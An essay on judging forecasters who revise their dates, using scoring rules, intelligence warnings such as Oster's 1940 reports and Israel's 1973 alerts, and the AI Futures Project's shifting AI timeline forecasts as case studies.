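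In 2021 the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a test for forecasters who change their minds too much. It compares a forecast's movement, the sum of its squared changes, with its uncertainty, p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. Uncertainty is largest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, and is zero once the outcome is known.

Suppose a forecaster now says p and will later say p′, which on average equals p. If d is the change, the expected uncertainty afterwards is:

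E[p′(1 − p′)] = p − (p² + E[d²]) = p(1 − p) − E[d²]

On average, each revision should reduce uncertainty by exactly as much as it adds to movement. Expected movement over the life of a question therefore equals the uncertainty at the start. If, across many questions, average movement is higher than average starting uncertainty, the forecaster is reacting to noise.

A started at 80% for "by the end of year 3?", so the expected movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, was 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A then moved from 80% to 78% to 71% and, after the court order, to 0%, a movement of 0.51. That is three times the expected amount, but any late opening would have produced the same total, and A had given a late opening a 20% chance. An opening in year 3 would have produced 0.09.

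Some single records are more informative. Suppose someone starts at 50%, goes to 70% after a month, and then switches between 30% and 70% every month for the next eleven months. The movement is 0.04 + 11 × 0.16 = 1.80, more than seven times the starting uncertainty. Because movement can't be negative, an honest forecaster's total will exceed seven times the expected amount less than one time in seven.

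A forecaster can also move too little. Suppose news justifies raising a forecast from 50% to 90%, but the forecaster raises it by 10 points a month for four months. Uncertainty falls by 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, while the movement is only 4 × 0.01 = 0.04.

William Nordhaus, another economist, proposed testing this in 1987 by checking whether past revisions predict the next one. If upward revisions tend to follow upward revisions, as they do for the slow forecaster, the forecaster is still adjusting to old news. If each revision tends to reverse the last, the forecaster has been overreacting.

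Nordhaus's test can also be applied, with care, to forecasts of quantities, including dates. The rule about expected changes holds for the forecaster's mean date but only roughly for the median. The drift also matters, because a series that ends before the event includes every small shift to a later date but not the event's arrival, which would have balanced those shifts.

### Scoring forecasts that change

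A's and B's original forecasts had nearly equal ranked probability scores, but scoring their revised forecasts can distinguish the two much better. The table below shows the score of the forecast each held in each year, given that the plant opened in year 4.

| Ranked probability score (lower is better) | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast held in year 1 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Forecast held in year 2 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
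| Forecast held in year 3, after the order | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Forecast held in year 4 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Average over four years | 0.39 | 0.82 |

Once the court order was public, both forecasters could allow for it, and their remaining disagreement was about the plant. B still expected slow building and scored worse for it. The scorer didn't have to decide whether the court order was a fair excuse. This works only if the interruption comes early enough for the forecasters to revise and the scorer fixes the averaging period in advance, because an average score is improper if questions can close early.

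*Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) points out another weakness of simple averages. The usual tournament score averages a forecaster's errors from the day of their first forecast, so people can improve it by waiting until the question gets easier. The mean daily Brier score fills in the missing days with the group's average forecast, but waiting can still help because the group usually improves too.

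Schuler and colleagues propose a time-weighted Brier score, in which errors count more as the question nears its end. They argue that if forecasting gets easier over time, a late error shows worse foresight than an early one. On this view, someone who starts out wrong and ends up right is a better forecaster than someone who does the opposite, because the second person's early success was probably luck.

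Researchers tested several rules on 414,168 scores from 9,694 forecasters in a four-year geopolitical tournament. They recommend the version whose weights rise linearly because it gave superforecasters better scores than the other rules. This reason is slightly circular because earlier researchers had selected the superforecasters by their Brier scores.

These rules differ in how they treat someone who moves the date just before the deadline. Suppose three forecasters estimate the probability that a plant will open within 36 months, and it doesn't. The first says 80% throughout. The second says 80% for 35 months and 5% in the last. The third says 80% for the first year and 30% afterwards.

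| Brier score (lower is better) | Last forecast only | Simple average | Later months count more | Month 24 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Moves in the last month | 0.003 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Moves after a year | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

If only the last forecast is scored, the late mover does best, even though their forecasts would have given the factory owner only one month's warning. The averages give nearly all the credit to the early mover. In the third column the weights rise from 1 in the first month to 36 in the last, which helps the late mover slightly and the early mover much more.

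Time weighting is harsh on forecasters when an outside delay comes late. If a strike begins a week before the opening, the largest weights fall on the months when a well-informed forecaster was most confident. The assumption that forecasting gets easier as the date approaches is wrong for delays that come without warning.

### Judging one well-timed prediction

The scores above assume that forecasters want a good score, but a consultant may care more about being hired. In *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, Deb, Pai and Said (2018) ask how a client should choose between good and bad forecasters when both want the job and will say whatever makes them look good.

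In the basic model, the truth has two possible values, and the forecaster gets a private clue about it in each period. A good forecaster's clues are right more often than a bad one's. After the last period, everyone sees an outcome, which may not always match the truth. The client sees the forecaster's reports and the outcome, then decides whether to hire the forecaster.

Any forecaster can look consistent by repeating the same answer. Consistency would be useful if the client could see the clues behind the predictions, because good clues tend to agree. Deb and colleagues prove that the best rule without randomness is to ask for one prediction at a chosen time and hire the forecaster if it is right. Forecasters then have no reason to lie, because only that prediction counts.

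The timing matters because clues accumulate. Suppose a good forecaster's clues are right 80% of the time and a bad one's 60%, each predicts whatever most of their clues suggest, and the outcome always reveals the truth:

| Clues received | Good forecaster is right | Bad forecaster is right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 5 | 94% | 68% | 26 points |
| 9 | 98% | 73% | 25 points |
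| 25 | Over 99% | 85% | 15 points |

The client should ask after about five clues. Later, even the bad forecaster has usually worked out the answer, so a correct prediction is weaker evidence of skill.

An outside delay reduces the gap because the outcome no longer reliably reflects what the forecaster was studying. If the builders' progress points to the right answer but strikes and courts reverse the outcome 20% of the time, the gap after five clues falls from 26 points to 16. One prediction is then a weaker test, but it is still the best test available in this model.

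A forecaster who moves the date just before the deadline gains and loses nothing under this scheme, because the client has stopped listening. This is compatible with weighting late errors more heavily, since a late wrong forecast can still be revealing even though the client learns little from a late correct one. Schuler and colleagues want to measure accuracy over the whole period, while Deb and colleagues want to make one hiring decision.

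The result extends to many kinds of forecasters and information, and it doesn't require the client to commit to the rule in advance. It applies only to outcomes with two values, such as the answer to "by the end of year 3?", and not to a full set of dates. Over long periods, a rule that hires people partly at random can do better. Someone running a factory also needs to hear about a court order even if it comes after the chosen time.

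### The AI Futures Project's dates

The *AI 2027* forecasters have published revisions often enough to be a useful case, but their dates refer to several milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is roughly an AI that a company would prefer, on its own, to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

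| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* authors | Takeoff to superintelligence | 2027 as the most likely year, medians later |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated Coder | Median January 2029 |
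| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Median January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | 50% before 2029 |
| Before November 2026 | Lifland | SAR | Median about 2030 |
| November 2026 | All authors of the update | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | All authors of the update | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

The dates 2027, late 2029 and 2027 again can't be compared directly because they describe different things. The first is a most likely year for a whole scenario, the second is one person's median for automated coding, and the third is about automated research. Of the series here, only Kokotajlo's for the Automated Coder keeps the same person, milestone and kind of date. It moved about a year and a half earlier between December and April, and about half a year earlier by August.

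In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave four reasons for the April change. Three came from measurements: they switched to a newer version of METR's time horizons, added results for three new models, and shortened their estimates of how long horizons take to double (Kokotajlo's from 5.5 months to 4). The fourth was a judgement about what the measurements meant. Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

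In August the ranges were still very wide. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives Kokotajlo's 10% and 90% dates for the Automated Coder as January 2027 and April 2030, and Lifland's as June 2027 and October 2070.

The same update includes a calculation that shows how easily such dates move. It subtracts 1 from the speed-up that AI gives programmers and assumes that the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. Getting there takes log₂(19/1) = 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, which the update derives from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be November 2027. With the 5-month doubling time but a current speed-up of 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered something like a lower bound, it would be spring 2030.

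### What METR found at Anthropic

The November revision was much larger. Kokotajlo had put even odds on SAR arriving before 2029, and Lifland, whom Zvi quotes, had a median of about 2030. Three months after the August update, Lifland and colleagues all thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. The biggest reason was METR's estimate.

METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal test results, computing data and staff. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training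 compute did not cause the acceleration.

The result depended on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

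According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In quick Slack polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

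METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

To get from this estimate to a forecast, Lifland and colleagues first separated AI's contribution from other causes. Applying METR's guess of 80% to the 1.9 figure gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, in line with their own estimate of 1.7. They then used several methods to date SAR:

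| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent pace with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate how much of Anthropic's research AI can automate | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate the research speed-up gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of their own model that match a 1.7 speed-up in November | February 2027 |

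These methods agree fairly well, but several of them rely on data from Anthropic, so they are not independent checks. The last method discards simulated histories that don't match the new estimate and averages over the rest. Fewer than 4% of the runs from Kokotajlo's August version of the model had such a speed-up, so the filter keeps only those, and they may be the least realistic ones. Lifland and colleagues also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May, which made the predicted date later. They looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion.

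### Noise, slow updating or new evidence?

A reading that seemed less than 4% likely could mean that the forecast was wrong, that the reading is wrong, or both. Suppose there was a 4% chance of a true speed-up of at least 1.7. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that METR would report such a figure 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were not. The chance that it is true is then:

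(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.20

If a false reading were only 1% likely, the answer would be 71%. So how far the forecasters should have revised their forecasts depends on how reliable METR's estimate is, which is hard for anyone else to judge because of the redactions. The 1.4 figure for all developers would have been much less surprising. If AI also caused 80% of that acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.3.

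Zvi argues that people who made large changes to their forecasts in November should have made many of them months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing this acceleration. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Zvi's argument is easier to make in hindsight, though he says he had already made his own major revisions. He doesn't go as far as the new forecast, and puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat under 50%.

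The August forecasters could not have had all of METR's evidence, which included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Without the newest model, the estimated acceleration was about 1.7 times instead of 1.9. New evidence therefore probably explains some of the November revision, but the estimates Anthropic had already published suggest that part of it was overdue.

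Other new evidence pointed the opposite way. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the slow growth of task lengths inside OpenAI as a reason to expect later dates. He used little if any Anthropic data, because Anthropic had not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. His evidence and METR's come largely from different companies and measure different things, so each could be right about what it measures.

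The revisions alone can't settle the question. Kokotajlo changed the Automated Coder date twice, making it earlier each time, but two changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance. Counting the November change as a third, although it concerns a different milestone, lowers that to a quarter. One would expect the dates to drift later while nothing has happened, so moving them earlier suggests the forecasters were responding to something. It doesn't show whether they responded too much or too late.

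One large revision does not prove excess movement either. If a forecaster's probability of SAR by the end of 2027 had risen from 25% to 60%, the movement would be 0.12, which is less than the starting uncertainty of 0.19.

Suppose a slow forecaster's revisions go in the same direction as the previous one 75% of the time, instead of 50%. A scorer would need about 23 pairs of consecutive revisions to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. With quarterly updates, that takes six years. Adding Lifland's and Halstead's revisions would help less than adding the same number of independent revisions, because all three forecasters use the same model and read the same reports. Each forecaster would also have to give a probability for the same milestone and deadline every time.

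## What a missed date does to a forecaster's reputation

Few listeners keep the years of records needed to tell a slow forecaster from an unlucky one. Most judge forecasters by the last few dates they remember. Intelligence officers know this problem well, because an attacker can postpone an attack after a spy has correctly reported its date.

### Attacks that came later than the warning

Hans Oster, a colonel in German military intelligence who opposed Hitler, passed secrets to his friend Gijsbertus Sas, the Dutch military attaché in Berlin. In early November 1939 he told Sas that Germany would attack in the west on 12 November. Hitler had chosen that date but put the attack off because he wanted clear skies for his air force. Historians usually count 29 postponements over that winter. Oster kept reporting new dates to Sas, who forwarded them. In January 1940 a German plane carrying part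 of the invasion plan came down in Belgium, which supported Oster's story but also gave Hitler another reason to wait until spring.

The Dutch commander-in-chief, Izaak Reynders, came to distrust Sas's reports, and other officers found it hard to believe that Oster, a German colonel, would betray his country's plans. In early April Oster correctly warned that Germany was about to invade Denmark and Norway. Sas told a Norwegian diplomat in Berlin, who did not pass the warning on to Oslo.

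On the evening of 9 May, Oster told Sas that the western attack would begin the next morning, and Sas telephoned The Hague. Later that night a senior Dutch intelligence officer called back and asked, in improvised code, whether Sas had consulted all the doctors about his wife's operation. Sas angrily replied that he had. Germany invaded at dawn. The Dutch army had already cancelled leave, so it was somewhat prepared, but its officers were still questioning their best source a few hours before the invasion.

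In the spring of 1973, Israel had reports that Egypt would attack in May. One of the sources was Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian official who spied for Israel. The chief of staff, David Elazar, put the army on alert, at considerable expense. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought war unlikely, and no attack came in May.

Historians still disagree about why Egypt did not attack in May. President Sadat wrote in his memoirs that he had never meant to attack then and was deceiving the Israelis. At other times he said he had postponed the war because of a coming summit between the Soviet and American leaders. Some historians think Syria needed more time. The May warning could therefore have been a false alarm or a correct report of a plan that changed.

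In Israel, the quiet spring strengthened Zeira's position. In early October he again judged war unlikely, although Egyptian and Syrian troops were massing at the borders. He believed Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel. On the night of 5 October, Marwan warned that war would start around sunset the next day. The government approved a large mobilisation only on the morning of 6 October. The attack began at about 2 p.m., a time Egypt and Syria had chosen only a few days earlier. Zeira later argued that Marwan had been a double agent, but the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, rejected this.

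It's hard to say how much the spring alert contributed to the October surprise. Zeira already held his theory before the alert, and Egypt worked hard to make its October preparations look like an exercise. The alert had some lasting benefits, since the army kept equipment and units it had added in the spring.

The shortest of these delays came before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On 11 February 2022 the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that Russia could invade before the Winter Olympics ended on 20 February, but that he could not pinpoint the day. Journalists soon reported that American officials had told allies that the invasion might come on 16 February. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, declared that date a day of national unity. A Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman said that Western war propaganda had failed, and mockingly asked for a schedule of the year's coming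 invasions. On 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to attack within days, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

Putin may have waited for the Olympics to end, and a Ukrainian intelligence official later said that Russia had postponed the invasion several times. The 16 February date may also never have been firm. Whatever the reason, the eight-day slip did little lasting harm to the Americans' reputation. The head of French military intelligence, whose service had doubted that Russia would launch a full invasion, lost his job the following month. American officials were right about Russia's intentions, but they overestimated its army, fearing that Kyiv could fall within days, which it didn't.

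### Grabo's advice on timing

Cynthia Grabo, an American intelligence analyst, spent much of her career watching for signs of attack. In the early 1970s she wrote a classified handbook on the subject, later published in shortened form as *Anticipating Surprise*. She advised analysts not to treat a warning as a forecast that an attack is imminent. They can often tell that a country is preparing to attack and may be able to judge that it intends to, but the date is what they are most likely to get wrong, because the attacker can change it at any time and for reasons that leave no trace.

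One of Grabo's main examples was the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Soviet troops had gathered around the country by late July. At the start of August, Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders met and appeared to settle their differences, and many people in the West relaxed. But the troops stayed where they were, and they invaded on the night of 20 August. Under Grabo's approach, an analyst would have reported in late July that the Soviet army was ready to invade, and would have kept the warning in force until the troops went home.

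In the terms used for the power plant, Grabo recommends giving the earliest date by which the preparations could be complete and the probability that the attack will ever come. This is good advice, but an army can't stay fully mobilised for months, so a commander eventually has to ask which week matters most. An honest forecaster would then spread probability over the coming weeks and say how much of it depends on the attacker keeping to the current plan.

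### Warnings that prevent the event

A warning can also look false because it worked. If the defenders mobilise, the attacker loses the advantage of surprise and may call off the attack. Michael Handel, who studied the 1973 war, called this a self-negating prophecy and pointed out that nobody can then be sure whether the mobilisation was necessary.

Suppose a spy correctly reports ten planned attacks. The defenders mobilise every time, and the attacker gives up on eight of them. A second spy invents ten reports, and by coincidence attacks follow two of them. Judged only by whether attacks happened, both spies were right two times out of ten, even though the first was right about all ten plans.

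Telling the two spies apart requires evidence of the attacker's plans. A serious attacker will have moved fuel, ammunition and field hospitals, and captured documents may later show when and why the order was cancelled. If the cancellation came after the attacker could have seen the mobilisation, that is some evidence that the mobilisation caused it. Requiring such evidence also protects listeners from the second spy, who can always claim that his warnings scared the enemy off.

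### How much false alarms reduce trust

Tornado warnings provide better data than wars because there are thousands of them. In about three quarters of American tornado warnings in recent decades, no tornado touched down in the warned area. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different rates of these false alarms. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. This is the strongest evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths, although Simmons and Sutter inferred people's reactions from the casualties instead of observing them directly.

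Survey results are less consistent. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues found in 2015 that residents of places with more false alarms and missed tornadoes thought their warnings less accurate. Those who thought so trusted the weather service less and were less likely to say they would act on its next warning. Also in 2015, Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms took less protective action. But the residents' estimates of the false-alarm rate had little to do with the real rate, and they disagreed about what a false alarm was. Some did not count a warning as false if a tornado had touched down nearby.

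In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed people in the southeastern United States and found no sign that a higher local rate of false alarms made them less likely to protect themselves. They concluded that fears of a complacent public may be overblown. In 1998 Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter had reached a similar conclusion about hurricanes. Many residents of the Carolina coast evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in July 1996, and for some of them it was a false alarm. When Hurricane Fran approached that September, the false alarm played little part in their decisions about whether to evacuate.

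Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect. In the 1980s the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers they were about to receive an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. Their bodies reacted less to the second threat. In 2015 Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a computer program's advice. Salting cost money, but leaving icy roads unsalted cost much more. Participants made worse decisions when the program gave either very many or very few false alarms. Slightly reducing the false alarms made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

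False alarms probably reduce trust, but the effect of a few is small and often hard to detect outside a laboratory. People who face a real tornado also look at the sky and ask their neighbours, while the Dutch general staff had fewer ways to check what Hitler was planning.

All of these studies measure warnings of events that didn't happen. The danger from a tornado is over once it misses a town, but the German army was still coming. If listeners treat a postponed event like a cancelled one, they relax while they are still in danger, so a late event could be worse for them than a false alarm.

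### Forecasters with a reputation to protect

Forecasters know that people will judge them by their revisions. In 1996 the economists Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole modelled a manager who learns about a project over time and wants to look like a fast learner. In their model, able managers get more precise information, so they change their minds a lot at the start and very little later.

A simplified version with dates shows why. Suppose everyone starts out unsure of a date by about 10 years (one standard deviation). Each year a good forecaster gets a clue that is typically off by 5 years, and a poor forecaster gets one that is typically off by 20. If both combine their clues correctly, the typical sizes of their revisions are:

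| | Good forecaster | Poor forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| First revision | 8.9 years | 4.5 years |
| Second revision | 3.0 years | 3.7 years |
| Third revision | 1.8 years | 3.1 years |
| Fourth revision | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |

A client who sees only a forecaster's revisions will take a large first revision as a sign of ability, but a large fourth one as a sign that the forecaster's earlier information was bad. Forecasters who care about their reputation therefore exaggerate their first revision to look well informed, and later revise less than the evidence justifies. Prendergast and Stole called managers who behave this way "impetuous youngsters" early on and "jaded old-timers" later.

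The client's inference is reasonable only if the clues arrive steadily and are all of the same kind. If a much better source of information appears in year 4, a good forecaster should make a large revision then, even though it will make them look like a bad forecaster to the client.

Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showed in 2006 that a wish to seem well informed can also stop forecasters from passing on what they know. Suppose everyone believes there is an 80% chance that a plant will open late. A forecaster has a private clue, of a kind that is right 65% of the time, which indicates that the plant will open on time. The chance of an on-time opening is now:

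(0.2 × 0.65) / (0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.35) = 0.32

The clue should raise everyone's estimate from 20% to 32%. But if the client only asks "late or on time?" and rewards whoever is right, the forecaster still does better to say "late". Every forecaster with such a clue will say the same, so the client learns nothing from them. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's fuller model, forecasters who are judged on how well informed they seem can communicate only in broad categories, even when they have precise information.

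A contest has the opposite effect. Suppose only the most accurate forecaster will become famous, and nine have already named 2035, which has a 40% chance of being the closest date. A tenth who also names 2035 has a 4% chance of winning if ties are broken at random. If 2030 has a 15% chance of being closest, the tenth has a better chance of winning by naming 2030, even while believing that 2035 is more likely. People who publicly forecast AI probably face both pressures, since they can get attention for a striking date and ridicule for a wrong one.

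Experiments suggest that people judge a change of mind less harshly than forecasters fear. Leslie John and colleagues (2019) found that entrepreneurs at a pitching competition usually refused to back down when judges challenged them, although the judges were more impressed by those who did. In follow-up experiments, people who stuck to a claim against the evidence seemed confident but less intelligent. Tamar Kreps and colleagues (2017) found that audiences reacted more harshly when leaders changed a position they had presented as moral, and called them hypocrites. A forecaster who uses a date to call for urgent action may get some of that reaction when the date changes, because the date then sounds like part of a cause.

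Admitting uncertainty seems to do forecasters little harm. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons (2018) gave people advice about sporting events and found that the recipients did not inherently dislike advisers who gave probabilities or ranges, although they did like advisers to sound confident. In experiments by Sarah Jenkins and colleagues (2018), an event happened after an expert had forecast that it probably would not. The expert lost less credibility if the forecast had given a number, such as 20%, than if it had used the word "unlikely".

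Vague dates can nevertheless be a rational choice for the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gains one unit of reputation if a deadline holds, loses three if it doesn't, and neither gains nor loses by saying "in the coming years". With a probability p that the deadline holds, naming it is worthwhile only if:

p − 3(1 − p) > 0, so p > 0.75

Suppose a forecaster gains one unit of reputation when a predicted date is met and loses three when it is missed. A forecaster who names the median date then loses one unit on average, and does better to name a much later date or none at all. The people who needed to know when to prepare get no useful date, because they punished misses so much more heavily than they rewarded successes.

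### The reaction to AI 2027's later dates

Kokotajlo already had a reputation when *AI 2027* came out. In 2021 he had published predictions for the next five years. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, his co-author Scott Alexander presented the success of those predictions as a reason to read the new scenario. Alexander admitted that some had been wrong. For example, Kokotajlo had predicted American restrictions on chip exports for mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. The post's subtitle was "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

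In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario, and that he now told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". An OpenAI employee known as Roon replied, "bro what". Marcus, who had called the scenario a work of fiction in the spring, treated the new date as an admission of failure in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He argued that the US government and the economy had reorganised themselves around a fantasy. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry, and said Krishnan had been misled. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) included the changed date in its list and quoted Krishnan as writing that "timelines keep expanding".

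Some critics wanted *AI 2027* retitled or retracted. In *AI 144 Thanks for the Models*, Zvi called the demand for a retraction absurd, because the title named the year its authors had thought most likely, and changing it with every new estimate would confuse readers more. He recalled that they had put the chance of powerful AI arriving by 2027 at roughly 30%, with Kokotajlo at about 40%. He thought it was fair to ask them to show their current median more prominently on the scenario's website. On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues had added a note there distinguishing 2027 from their medians.

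The story reached the general press in January 2026, after the group released a new forecasting model. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a Guardian article, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The AI Futures Project replied that some newspapers had wrongly implied that the authors were once confident of 2027, and that others had wrongly attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the model's website produced from Lifland's assumptions. The group accepted part of the blame for the comparisons between its old most likely year and its new medians, because it had not displayed the old medians prominently. It also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's assumptions first.

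In this reply, the group denied ever having been confident of 2027. People sometimes wrongly summarise it as saying that 2027 had never been the group's median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025, for most of the time he was working on the scenario. By the time of publication, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

The critics had also noticed a real change in the medians. In the nine months to January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, a slip of two and a half years if 2028 is counted as the middle of that year. Even with a constant chance of the event each month, nine months passing without it would have moved the median by only nine months. Readers who compared the new median with the title would have seen a slip of nearly three and a half years, so the press exaggerated the change by about a year. Lifland's median moved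 by three and a half years but attracted far less attention.

*AI 2027* could have caused less confusion. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By the time that median moved, rewriting the scenario for 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work. He also said they wrote two endings partly so that readers wouldn't think they were more confident than they were. That may have helped readers see their uncertainty about the ending, but the title still contained only one year.

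Readers also disagreed about what the changes meant. One commenter on Zvi's blog respected the authors' honesty but lost confidence in their ability to predict, because every update seemed to add a year. Another replied that a few years' adjustment did not change the scenario's message. The next large revision, in April 2026, moved Kokotajlo's dates earlier, and he and his colleagues subtitled their update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

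### After the November 2026 update

In the title of their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues said that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 "after all". They said they had published the update quickly because the subject was urgent, and that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Kokotajlo wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry".

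This time people argued less about the forecasters' record and more about the evidence behind the new dates. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), some people who had been more sceptical of such warnings partly changed their views. But critics questioned how independently METR could judge Anthropic when it needed the company's cooperation. One co-author of METR's report received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR disclosed this and said its updated rules would require someone in that position to step aside. METR takes no money from AI companies. Meanwhile, OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one.

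Zvi wrote that past predictive failures were not what mattered, and that people should prepare for superintelligence in 2027 without treating it as certain. He is right that an old miss is no reason to ignore new evidence. But someone who can't see that evidence because Anthropic has redacted it has to rely partly on the judgement of people who have seen or interpreted it, so those people's track records are relevant.

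Naam thinks the forecasts badly overestimate what AI can do in real work, but he called the forecasters competent and honest, and said they had done their best at a time when nobody had data from real workplaces. Many people, by contrast, accused Todd of believing the hype of AI company leaders when he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. By October 2026, he thought he had underestimated the speed of progress.

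### When a missed date should cost trust

How much trust to withdraw depends on how often a well-informed source would miss. Suppose the Dutch had started out 80% sure that Sas's informant really knew Hitler's plans. A rumour-monger who names dates at random might miss 98% of the time. If the Dutch also assumed that a real informant would miss only 30% of the time, one miss should have lowered their confidence to:

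(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.98) = 0.55

After five misses, the Dutch would have been only about 1% sure of their informant. But Hitler kept moving the date, and if he moved four out of every five, even a perfect informant would miss 80% of the time. One miss would then lower their confidence only to 77%, and five would lower it to 59%. The Dutch had good reason to doubt each new date but much less reason to doubt the informant, particularly after the plane crash in Belgium.

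A warning can be worth acting on even after trust in the informant has fallen. If the informant is 59% likely to be genuine, and a genuine informant's date has a 20% chance of holding, the next date has about a 12% chance of being right. If preparing for an attack costs one twentieth of what it would save, preparing is worthwhile whenever that chance exceeds 5%.

Listeners can make the same mistake in favour of a sceptic, by treating an attack that doesn't come on time as strong evidence that none is coming. Suppose that in May 1973 an Israeli minister thought Zeira's theory and the view that Egypt was preparing for war but might delay it were equally likely. Suppose also that May would be quiet if Zeira was right, and had a 60% chance of being quiet if the other view was right. A quiet May should then have raised the minister's confidence in Zeira's theory only from 50% to 63%.

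These calculations assume that the event is still possible and that listeners can learn something about the cause of the delay. A forecaster deserves less trust when the preparations they described should be visible by now and aren't, or when they blame each miss on a new risk they had never mentioned. It is also fair to mark a forecaster down for stating a date with more confidence than the evidence allowed, even if the event happens later. For example, a court order that delayed the event would not excuse a forecaster who had told the factory owner that year 3 was certain.

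A listener should also judge a forecaster's dates separately from their honesty and their other predictions. An engineer whose project dates are always two years too early may still be the best judge of whether a project will work at all, and clients can add two years to the dates. If the errors vary unpredictably, clients can't make that correction and should rely on the dates less, however honest the engineer is.

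*AI 2027* is closer to the second kind of record. Within about eighteen months, its authors' medians moved years later and then years earlier, so readers are right not to plan around any single date from them, as the authors' own wide ranges also imply. But readers were wrong to conclude that the forecast had proved false, because its year had not begun when Marcus declared it postponed. Some of its interim predictions had already come late by 2025, which was evidence about its pace. But a forecaster's change of mind, including Kokotajlo's later change back to 2027, is only an opinion about whether the original forecast will fail, not an outcome.

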